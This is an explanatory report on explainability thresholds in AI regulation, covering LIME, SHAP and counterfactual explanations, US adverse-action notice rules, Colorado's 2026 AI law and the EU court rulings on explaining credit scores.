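# Explainability thresholds in AI regulation and what they can guarantee

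## What it means to require that an AI system be explainable

An explainability requirement allows an organisation to use an AI system, or rely on its outputs, only if someone can account for those outputs to a stated standard. Lawmakers and supervisors have written such requirements for fields including lending, public administration, medicine and banking, and the minimum standard (the explainability threshold) differs from rule to rule. The rules address a difficulty with many machine-learning models, which reach their predictions by combining thousands or even billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. An organisation can therefore know from testing how often a model is right without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

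Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a model scored the application below the bank's cut-off. The applicant will want to understand the refusal, find any grounds for contesting it, and learn what would bring a different answer next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets these three aims for explanations to people in her position. The loan officer wants to know whether a human should overrule the score in this case. The staff who test the model want to know whether it has picked up some irrelevant pattern. The regulator is concerned less with this applicant than with whether the model treats all applicants lawfully and whether the bank understands the risks it is taking on.

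These needs only partly overlap. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a report on a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore, describes an applicant called Alice whose bank refuses her without giving reasons. Alice cannot improve her next application. If the model learned a bias from its training data, that bias will also keep harming other applicants, and a letter telling Alice exactly how to qualify might not expose it.

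### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explainability from interpretability. The paper was published by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. It defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why the model recommended refusing an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, such as how it arrived at that recommendation. By these definitions, an interpretable model is also explainable, but a model whose inner workings no one understands may still be explainable to some degree. The paper proposes that financial supervisors accept some hard-to-explain models under safeguards.

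The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two terms the other way round. In its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why, including what the decision means to the user. The law firm Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) offers another scheme. It defines interpretability as how understandable and helpful an output is to its intended user, and splits explainability into five kinds, including "model explainability", which requires an understanding of the inner mechanism, and "rationale explainability", which requires only the main drivers of a decision. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed official documents from the EU, the US and the UK in *Explainability in AI Policies* and found that they often rest on coarse notions of explanation, partly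 because there is no agreement on what counts as a valid one. Anyone reading a rule therefore has to check what it requires, because the word "explainability" alone is too vague to show that.

Transparency is broader than explainability. Chen takes it to cover openness about the whole system: notice that AI is involved, where the data came from, which algorithms the developer chose, and what the known risks are. A bank could disclose all of this, along with its source code, without helping a rejected loan applicant understand why she was refused. Chen doubts that publishing full source code is feasible, given trade secrets, or that it would be much use to people who cannot read it. Conversely, the bank could tell the applicant exactly what change would have got her the loan without disclosing anything about the model's design, as Wachter and colleagues recommend.

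### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning they need no separate explanation. With a short decision tree, or a table that awards points for income and deducts them for missed payments, the loan officer can trace the refusal by hand. Readability depends on size as well as type, however. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so a tree with hundreds of branches is hard to follow even though it is a type of model considered interpretable. Even a readable model may not fully account for a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a lender may combine the predicted chance of default with other considerations, and approve a risky borrower who will pay a high interest rate. Explaining the model would then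 give the applicant only part of the reason for the decision.

For models too complex to read, developers rely on post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the output afterwards. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a refusal, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues see global explanations as mainly the concern of developers, validators and regulators, while individual customers look for local ones.

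In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to using post hoc explanations when the stakes are high. She argues that they can never be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the person reading it cannot tell whether hers is one of them. An explanation can also match a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model built on race could reproduce many of the predictions and yield the explanation "this person is high-risk because they are black", although the original never used race.

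Researchers disagree about whether lenders could use readable models instead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, like Chen, accept that complex models often predict better. Rudin says it is a myth that interpretability must come at the expense of accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. Her evidence includes a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes and predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that draws on more than 130 factors, and US courts use it in bail and parole decisions. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from being able to interpret the results and repair the data. She concedes that deep learning has major advantages in tasks such as image recognition. Loan files are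 much more like the data in her favourable cases than like photographs, so her argument is strong for credit, though it has to be tested on each lender's data. If she is right about a given portfolio, that lender could comply with a rule requiring a readable model with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Three methods of explaining a complex model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model around a single case. For the refused loan, LIME generates many altered copies of the application, runs each through the bank's model, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Formally, the explanation is the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g approximates the model f in the neighbourhood π of the application,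 and Ω measures how complicated g is. A simpler g will usually approximate f less well, so the formula balances the two. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the application, there may be no faithful weighted sum.

Within those limits, LIME can reveal flaws that an accuracy figure alone would hide. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and scored 94% on held-out examples. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

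SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the credit or blame for an output among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule of division from game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a team's winnings among its players. Start from a baseline prediction that uses none of the applicant's details. Reveal her details one at a time and note how far each moves the prediction. Because the size of each move can depend on what came earlier, repeat this for every possible order and average:

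φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of f(inputs revealed before i, plus i) − f(inputs revealed before i)

The attributions φᵢ add up to the gap between the baseline and the applicant's own prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up contributions, only the Shapley division matches this gap, gives nothing to absent inputs, and never cuts an input's share when its influence grows. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows (ten inputs already have 3,628,800 possible orders), so software usually approximates the average by sampling.

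A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, without saying how much each factor contributed to it. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They ideally want the smallest such change, but accept that offering several different ones may be more helpful. The smallest change can be useless if the person can't make it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack, with the explanation that it would not have done so had he been a woman. They suggest assigning a penalty to each change so that the search favours things a person can alter.

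### One refusal explained in two ways

A simple lending rule shows how much the results of these methods can differ. A bank grants a loan only if the applicant has a good income and no arrears (overdue debts). Each test scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the decision is income × arrears record, where 1 means approval. The applicant in this example fails both tests and is compared with one who passes both and gets the loan.

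We can change the successful applicant's income and arrears to match the refused applicant's, one at a time. If we lower the income first, the decision drops from 1 to 0, a change of −1, and adding the arrears changes nothing further. If we add the arrears first, they account for the −1 and lowering the income changes nothing further. Averaging over the two orders gives each input −½. These sum to −1, the full difference between approval and refusal, so the result is correct as an attribution.

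This explanation is misleading as advice. An applicant who reads that her arrears account for half of the refusal may well pay them off first, expecting at least some improvement. But her income still fails, so the result is still 0 × 1 = 0 and the bank refuses her again. The bank would also refuse her if she raised her income but left the arrears unpaid. The only counterfactual explanation changes both inputs together.

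Suppose a second bank approves anyone who passes either test. The same applicant fails both, so this bank refuses her too. This time, whichever input is changed first, the first change has no effect and the second causes the refusal, so the average is again −½ for each input. The attributions are identical to those at the first bank, even though she needs to fix only one problem to be approved at the second.

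Fernández-Loría and colleagues built the same contrast with three inputs, then added a third rule under which an input receives an attribution of exactly zero even though changing it alone would reverse the decision. This happens because the input's positive and negative effects cancel out across the orders. They add that the designers of attribution methods never meant them to explain decisions in this sense. The attributions also depend on the baseline. At the first bank, the baseline could be a pool of applicants instead of the successful applicant. If half the pool have a good income and half, independently, have no arrears, a quarter of the pool would get the loan. The refused applicant's attributions then shrink from −½ to −⅛ each, though neither she nor the rule has changed.

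Attribution can still be useful to the bank or its regulator. SHAP values aggregated over thousands of applications can help show which factors contribute most to credit scores in general, which a single counterfactual cannot do. Counterfactuals also involve choices. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a manager may be content to hear that the applicant's income was below average, whereas a comparison with similar people whom the bank approved is more useful to the applicant.

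### Five choices inside a threshold

A rule requiring only that "the system must be explainable" doesn't specify how explainable it must be. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that a supervisor who honestly assesses whether a model is explainable will often conclude "yes, to a certain extent", and that how much is enough depends on the context and on what the assessor requires. Setting that threshold takes at least five separate choices, each of which can be modest or strict.

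| Choice | A modest demand on the lender | A stricter demand |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the explanation | The bank's own model testers | The testers, the regulator and every refused applicant |
| What the explanation covers | The main reasons for one refusal | The model's behaviour across all applicants as well |
| How faithful it must be | It matches the model on most applications | It reproduces the model's actual calculation |
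| How intelligible it must be | A trained analyst can follow it | An applicant with no training can follow it and act on it |
| What follows if the lender misses the standard | The lender records the gap and adds human review | The lender may not use the model |

The first two choices appear in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), for which a legal expert sorted the Act's explanation duties partly by whom they address and what they require someone to explain. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) treats the next two as separate principles, one requiring that the intended audience understand the explanation and the other that the explanation correctly reflect how the system produced its output. An explanation can satisfy either and fail the other. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report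 sharply different positions on the consequences of inadequate explainability. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats an outside supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it, while the international association of insurance supervisors suggests guardrails and human oversight where a highly complex system cannot reach the desired level of explainability.

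So a "high" threshold could be high in any row of the table, and two regulators who both claim to set one may require quite different things. Requirements in different rows can also conflict. By Rudin's argument, requiring exact faithfulness in effect requires an inherently interpretable model. If every applicant must receive an explanation, the lender may worry about trade secrets or about people gaming the score. The conflict that matters most in practice is between faithfulness and intelligibility. Phillips and colleagues accept that a detailed explanation may be accurate but of little use to some audiences, and that a brief one may be easy to follow but incomplete. They compare how a neuroscientist would describe the same finding to a colleague and to a first-year student.

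Experiments give some support to the idea that longer explanations serve people less well. In a study of 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues (2018), summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), longer explanations with more repeated variables slowed participants down and left them less satisfied. But *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that complexity had little bearing on how satisfied people were with a counterfactual, provided that they found it feasible and trusted it. Some people also want more detail. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study using loan applications, ten participants wanted to know why the system had given particular inputs the weights it did. Length therefore seems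 to matter less than whether the extra detail helps with the reader's task.

Satisfaction is a poor target for a regulator. In an experiment with more than 1,500 participants, described in the same review, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including the wrong ones. An explanation can be easy to read and still make a loan officer worse at catching errors.

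### Separate levels for separate audiences

The engineering body IEEE organised its standard 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022) around the first choice, the audience. The standard covers autonomous systems, from robots to loan-recommendation software. It sets five levels of transparency for each group of stakeholders: users, the general public, those who certify a system, those who investigate its failures, and expert advisers in legal proceedings (IEEE Standards Association, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and gives shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots.

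| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
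| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | A log that adds the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The scales are independent, so a robot can reach level 4 for investigators and only level 1 for its users without this being a defect under the standard. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional hospital cleaning robot. Its maker aims for level 3 with investigators but omits the "why" and "what if" functions for users, reasoning that a machine with so few behaviours can signal them with lights and sounds. For a system that refuses loans, the same reasoning would probably favour including those functions.

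The draft makes transparency testable by requiring only that a feature be demonstrably present at each level. Its definition does require information to be honest, but neither of these two scales grades how closely a robot's spoken explanation matches its actual processing. A system also needs to reach only level 1 for a single group to count as "compliant". Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare claim of compliance misleading, and want makers to report the level for each group. A separate assessment of a system's ethical risks would determine how much transparency it needs.

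## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for consumer lending rules, summarised the requirement's purposes in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The requirement discourages discrimination because lenders know they must explain a refusal. It also helps applicants improve their credit, or correct the lender if it relied on wrong information.

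Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender must also give notice when it closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. It must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Citing "internal standards or policies" isn't enough, nor is writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

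The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule, sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt her, so the letter can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence."

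The duty to give reasons sets a strict standard for accuracy and modest standards for most other things. Debevoise reads it as requiring the main drivers of a decision but not the weight of each one, and argues that this is reasonable because a human loan officer could not state her exact weights either. This is a fair defence of the letter's contents but a weaker argument against requiring more. A lender can rerun a model with a higher income or a lower debt and record the result, which nobody can do with a loan officer's past state of mind.

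### From a score to a reason code

Lenders usually pick their reasons from a list of standard phrases, known as reason codes. A lender that uses a points table can find the right codes by subtraction. If the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 70, for example, the lender has to compare her with other applicants to find out where she fell short. The CFPB's commentary approves comparing her either with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants.

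| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 34 | 4 | 46 | 16 |
| Card balances | 18 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| Length of credit history | 14 | 17 | 3 | 26 | 12 |
| Recent applications for credit | 8 | 18 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 70 | 101 | 31 | 108 | 38 |

Suppose the lender gives the applicant's two largest shortfalls as its reasons. Compared with people who just passed, her largest shortfalls are in her card balances and recent applications for credit. Compared with everyone, they are in her payment record and the length of her credit history. Letters based on the two comparisons would have no reason in common, although the applicant, the points table and the decision are the same. People who just pass at this lender tend to have weak or short records and make up for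 them with low balances, so her balances stand out next to theirs. The lender could list all four factors, but then she would not know which mattered most.

The two letters also suggest different remedies. The first suggests paying down her cards and making no new applications for a while, and the second suggests years of punctual payments. Neither is certain to work. The lender would still refuse her if both factors in the first letter improved to the level of applicants who barely passed, which would raise her score by 24 points to 94. It would also refuse her if both factors in the second letter improved to the average applicant's level, which would raise her score by 28 points to 98.

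A complex model has no column of points to subtract, so the lender has to construct one with an attribution method such as SHAP, whose baseline serves as the comparison group. SHAP would return exactly the shortfalls shown above for this points table, but when a model's inputs interact, it can give the same attributions for different rules, as at the two banks described earlier. Under the commentary, a lender can use other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. But both of those need a separate score for each factor, which a complex model doesn't produce, so a lender using SHAP may have no results to compare against.

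Next the lender ranks the factors that lowered the score. A model with hundreds of inputs often has several that measure nearly the same thing, and the lender must decide whether to group them. If three measures of card debt each lowered the applicant's score by 5 points and missed payments lowered it by 9, missed payments come first when the lender ranks every input separately. If the lender groups the three debt measures, card debt comes first with 15 points.

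Finally, the lender translates each input into a phrase. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and the lender can tick the ones that apply. If the true factor is not on the list, the rule requires the lender to add its own phrase rather than tick the closest one. Each of these steps can be defensible, but the letter still depends heavily on choices the applicant never sees.

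### Tests of the explanation tools

All this assumes that the attribution method finds factors that actually influenced the model. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, tested this assumption with the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). The researchers built lending models of varying complexity from credit bureau data and examined tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods. To test fidelity, they changed the inputs a tool had named as drivers of a refusal and checked whether the predicted risk of default moved more than when they changed randomly chosen inputs. Some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered, for both complex and simple models. Others did much worse, and no tool was best at every task.

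That is good evidence that a lender with a complex model can meet at least part of the accuracy requirement, provided that it tests its tool. But a tool can beat a random choice of inputs by identifying four that matter while missing a fifth that matters more, and Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons.

Different methods also produce different reasons. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues ran six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of them German loan records. For the same prediction, the methods' lists of top inputs often differed in which inputs they contained, the order of those inputs or the direction of their effect. When the researchers asked data scientists how they dealt with such conflicts, many described rules of thumb, such as going with a method they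 already favoured.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The two shortfall columns in the table above disagree completely, yet each is a correct answer to a slightly different question. But disagreement leaves a lender some freedom to choose which reasons to give, and the lender could favor the less embarrassing ones.

Later work found that rare defaults add to the problem. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* (2024), Yujia Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan used records of UK home loans from 2016 to 2020 and found that explanations from both LIME and SHAP became less stable as they made defaults rarer in the data. Most borrowers repay, so loan books usually have a similar imbalance.

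### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if its algorithm prevents it from identifying them, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence. The Bureau wrote that the Act and Regulation B do not permit lenders to use complex algorithms when doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. On this reading, the duty to send a letter is also an explainability threshold, because a lender that can't explain a model's refusals may not use the model to refuse credit.

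In a footnote, the Bureau noted that post hoc explanation methods only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The Bureau did not ban SHAP or set a minimum level of fidelity. It left lenders to show that their explanations were accurate but did not say what evidence would be enough.

The CFPB's *Adverse Action Notification Requirements and Proper Use of Sample Forms* (2023) bars lenders using AI from relying on the checklist of sample reasons unless those reasons specifically and accurately reflect the decision. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped or what she bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender would need to give details such as the kind of shop or goods.

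The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the day the Bureau withdrew 67 documents. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push*, the Bureau wanted to reduce compliance burdens, avoid overlap with other agencies and remove guidance that went beyond the law. The Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that the Bureau would keep reviewing the documents.

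The withdrawal left the Act, Regulation B and the commentary unchanged, and nearly all of the 2022 circular's conclusions were based on them. They contain no exception for models that are hard to understand, so a lender that cannot identify its principal reasons for refusing credit still breaks the rule, and an applicant can still sue under the Act. The demand that lenders validate post hoc explanations no longer has explicit backing, but a lender would probably struggle to defend the accuracy of its reasons without something similar.

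The 2023 circular is a bigger loss for applicants because it asked for more detail than the commentary plainly requires. A lender that now gives "purchasing history" as a reason can defend that reason by citing the commentary's approval of "length of residence". In November 2025 the Bureau proposed a substantial change to Regulation B, chiefly on whether a neutral lending policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, but the proposal did not aim to change the notice of reasons.

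### Colorado's wider duty

As the federal agency pulled back, Colorado adopted a duty that covers far more than credit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It governs automated systems that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for some insurers and health-care bodies. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Soon after the signing, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date in *A view from DC* (2026) in late November.

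When such a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. She may then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so.

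The statute does not list the reasons for a decision among the things a deployer must disclose, but the Colorado Department of Law added them when it drafted the rules. The August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required deployers to give the principal reasons "with specificity", in language close to Regulation B's, and gave "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific example. It also went beyond the federal rule. Deployers would have to disclose any score a reason rested on, and identify any inference about the person it rested on, along with the data behind that inference. In one example, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit and tells her that her risk score for damaging the property was 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

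Under the proposed rules, a deployer that could not give the principal reasons would not comply. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded that employers could not use a tool for Colorado decisions if its vendor could not supply the reasons behind individual outputs. The proposal sets the same threshold as the CFPB's withdrawn circular, but does so in a state rule and extends it to hiring.

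The department revised the draft in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at the start, and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. The department had adopted its rules by early December. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

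A lender that sends a federal notice does not have to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal one also meets Colorado's requirements. Regulation B does not require the lender's letter to mention a model, so many lenders will probably have to add a statement that an automated system influenced the decision, with instructions for learning more.

Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties and consumer rights, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Unlike ECOA, the act gives individuals no new right to sue. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the work in the first budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

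### What an accurate reason leaves out

An applicant who receives specific and accurate reasons may still be unable to judge whether the lender was right to refuse her. How well she can judge depends on what went wrong.

The letter works well when the lender relied on incorrect information. If it gives missed payments as the reason and the applicant has never missed one, she knows that there is an error and roughly where to look for it. Congress intended this use, and both the federal and the Colorado duties serve it.

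A refusal letter helps an applicant much less when the lender's facts about her are right. Suppose two lenders refuse her and both cite length of residence. One has checked thousands of past loans and found that people who moved recently default more often than others with the same incomes and payment records. The other uses a model that learned the pattern from one unusual batch of loans, and length of residence doesn't predict default among its current applicants. Both letters are accurate, because the factor did lower her score at both lenders. She would need the validation results to tell which refusal was sound, and neither lender has to send her those. Colorado's right of correction would not help her, since it excludes predictions and scores. A human reviewer might, but only if the reviewer were willing to doubt the model.

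Discrimination is even harder to detect from a single refusal letter. Length of residence may correlate with race or age in a particular city, yet a lender can give this reason without embarrassment, which weakens the deterrent Congress was relying on. The evidence would be in records of how the lender treated thousands of other people. A regulator can demand those records, but an applicant would normally have to sue to see them.

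Lenders could tell applicants more without revealing their models. If the woman with 70 points knew her score, the pass mark and her shortfall on each factor, she could see that fixing two of the four problems might not be enough. Colorado's draft included some of this information, but a tenant who learns that she scored 82 still doesn't know what score would have spared her the larger deposit. A lender could also add a counterfactual explanation, as long as it warned the applicant that retraining the model might change the answer. Under European law, people have begun to get some explanation of how their credit scores were produced. Such details would help applicants plan their next application, but checking whether the points table gives points for the right things requires data on other people's repayments.

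## Explaining credit scores in Austria and Germany

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator concluded that her finances weren't sound enough after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had scored her automatically. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the company had reached its score. Her dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), where *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set out what a scoring company must tell the people it scores.

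CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, they can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

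Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more, and the company went to court. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company because CK still could not understand how the score had come about. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, which was final. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing further since the ruling. CK then sued the city.

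The Vienna court then appointed an expert to help it decide exactly what the company had to hand over. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's account against other cases.

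The information she had received showed a very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month, so the company seemed to have explained something other than the calculation that led to the refusal. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether people may verify what a company tells them, since otherwise any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless.

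### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation, which must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest automated decisions under Article 22. People cannot contest a decision properly without understanding the reasons for it.

The Court ruled that a company may not answer by sending only a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company also cannot argue that its system is too complicated to explain. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had recommended this kind of counterfactual explanation eight years earlier.

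The judgment therefore sets a standard for faithfulness ("actually applied") and one for intelligibility ("concise"), which are hard to meet together for a complex model. A counterfactual can meet both because it can be short and exactly true. If the company runs its model again with a longer stay at CK's address and she passes, it can tell her so in one sentence. But she would not learn from that sentence whether her age or sex had counted. The Court also requires that she be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, so a single counterfactual would probably have to come with a list of the inputs. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), also refers to how the company used the data, but it isn't binding.

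The judges were firmest about the two conflicting results. CK may see the credit profile that the operator received, and if it differs from the score Dun & Bradstreet reported to her, the company must explain the difference. It cannot satisfy the law by clearly explaining a more favourable calculation that played no part in the refusal.

The CJEU gave CK less power to verify the explanation than the Vienna court had hoped for. She may check that the company holds correct data about her, but the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or give her a right to test the explanation against other people's scores. If the company describes its method inaccurately but plausibly, CK is unlikely to discover this by herself.

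### Claims of trade secrecy

Dun & Bradstreet had argued from the start that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported the company, since the national data protection statute excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state may not fix the result in advance.

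Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the affected person may see. According to the preamble to the GDPR, these considerations should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

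This is a much stronger check than the one in Colorado, where a company may withhold a trade secret as long as it says it is doing so. A judge who has the formula can check whether it really is a trade secret. The judge could also compare the formula with what the company told CK, which CK cannot do. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should make this comparison. In its answer, the CJEU mentioned only weighing interests to decide how much access to give, so a national judge could decide what CK may see without testing whether the explanation is true.

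The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna for a decision. Few people would go through this over a €10 phone contract. Later applicants will probably benefit most, if their scoring companies would rather explain their scoring than go to court.

### When a score is already a decision

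The phone operator turned CK down, not Dun & Bradstreet, and an operator that buys a score may not know how the seller calculated it. If only the operator had made a "decision", it would have the duty to explain but lack the information to do so. Dun & Bradstreet would have the information but could say that it had only calculated a score.

The CJEU had dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the Court held an agency's score to be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender or other customer relies on it heavily. The agency then needs one of the permitted grounds for automated decisions and must explain the score. The CJEU had paused CK's case to wait for this ruling. The Vienna court kept its questions afterwards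 because the SCHUFA judgment established who has to explain a score, but not what a sufficient explanation contains.

There is no general definition of how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. A bank that refuses everyone below 600 points clearly relies on it heavily, but one that treats the score as one of six considerations may not. Both the bank and the agency can therefore find it convenient to describe the score as a minor factor.

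Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has placed a separate duty on lenders that leaves less room for this. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer takes the final decision. According to Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the consumer is entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. Górski adds that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not apply here, because it covers only cases where no other EU law grants such a right.

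The directive concerns credit, though, and an ordinary phone contract isn't a loan, so someone in CK's position would still need to use the GDPR and show that the operator had relied heavily on the score.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA is a private company with data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany. On 17 March 2026 it replaced its old scoring method with a points table. The old method used about 250 data points, by Huertas's account, and the new one uses twelve criteria. SCHUFA assigns points for each criterion, and the total falls between 100 and 999.

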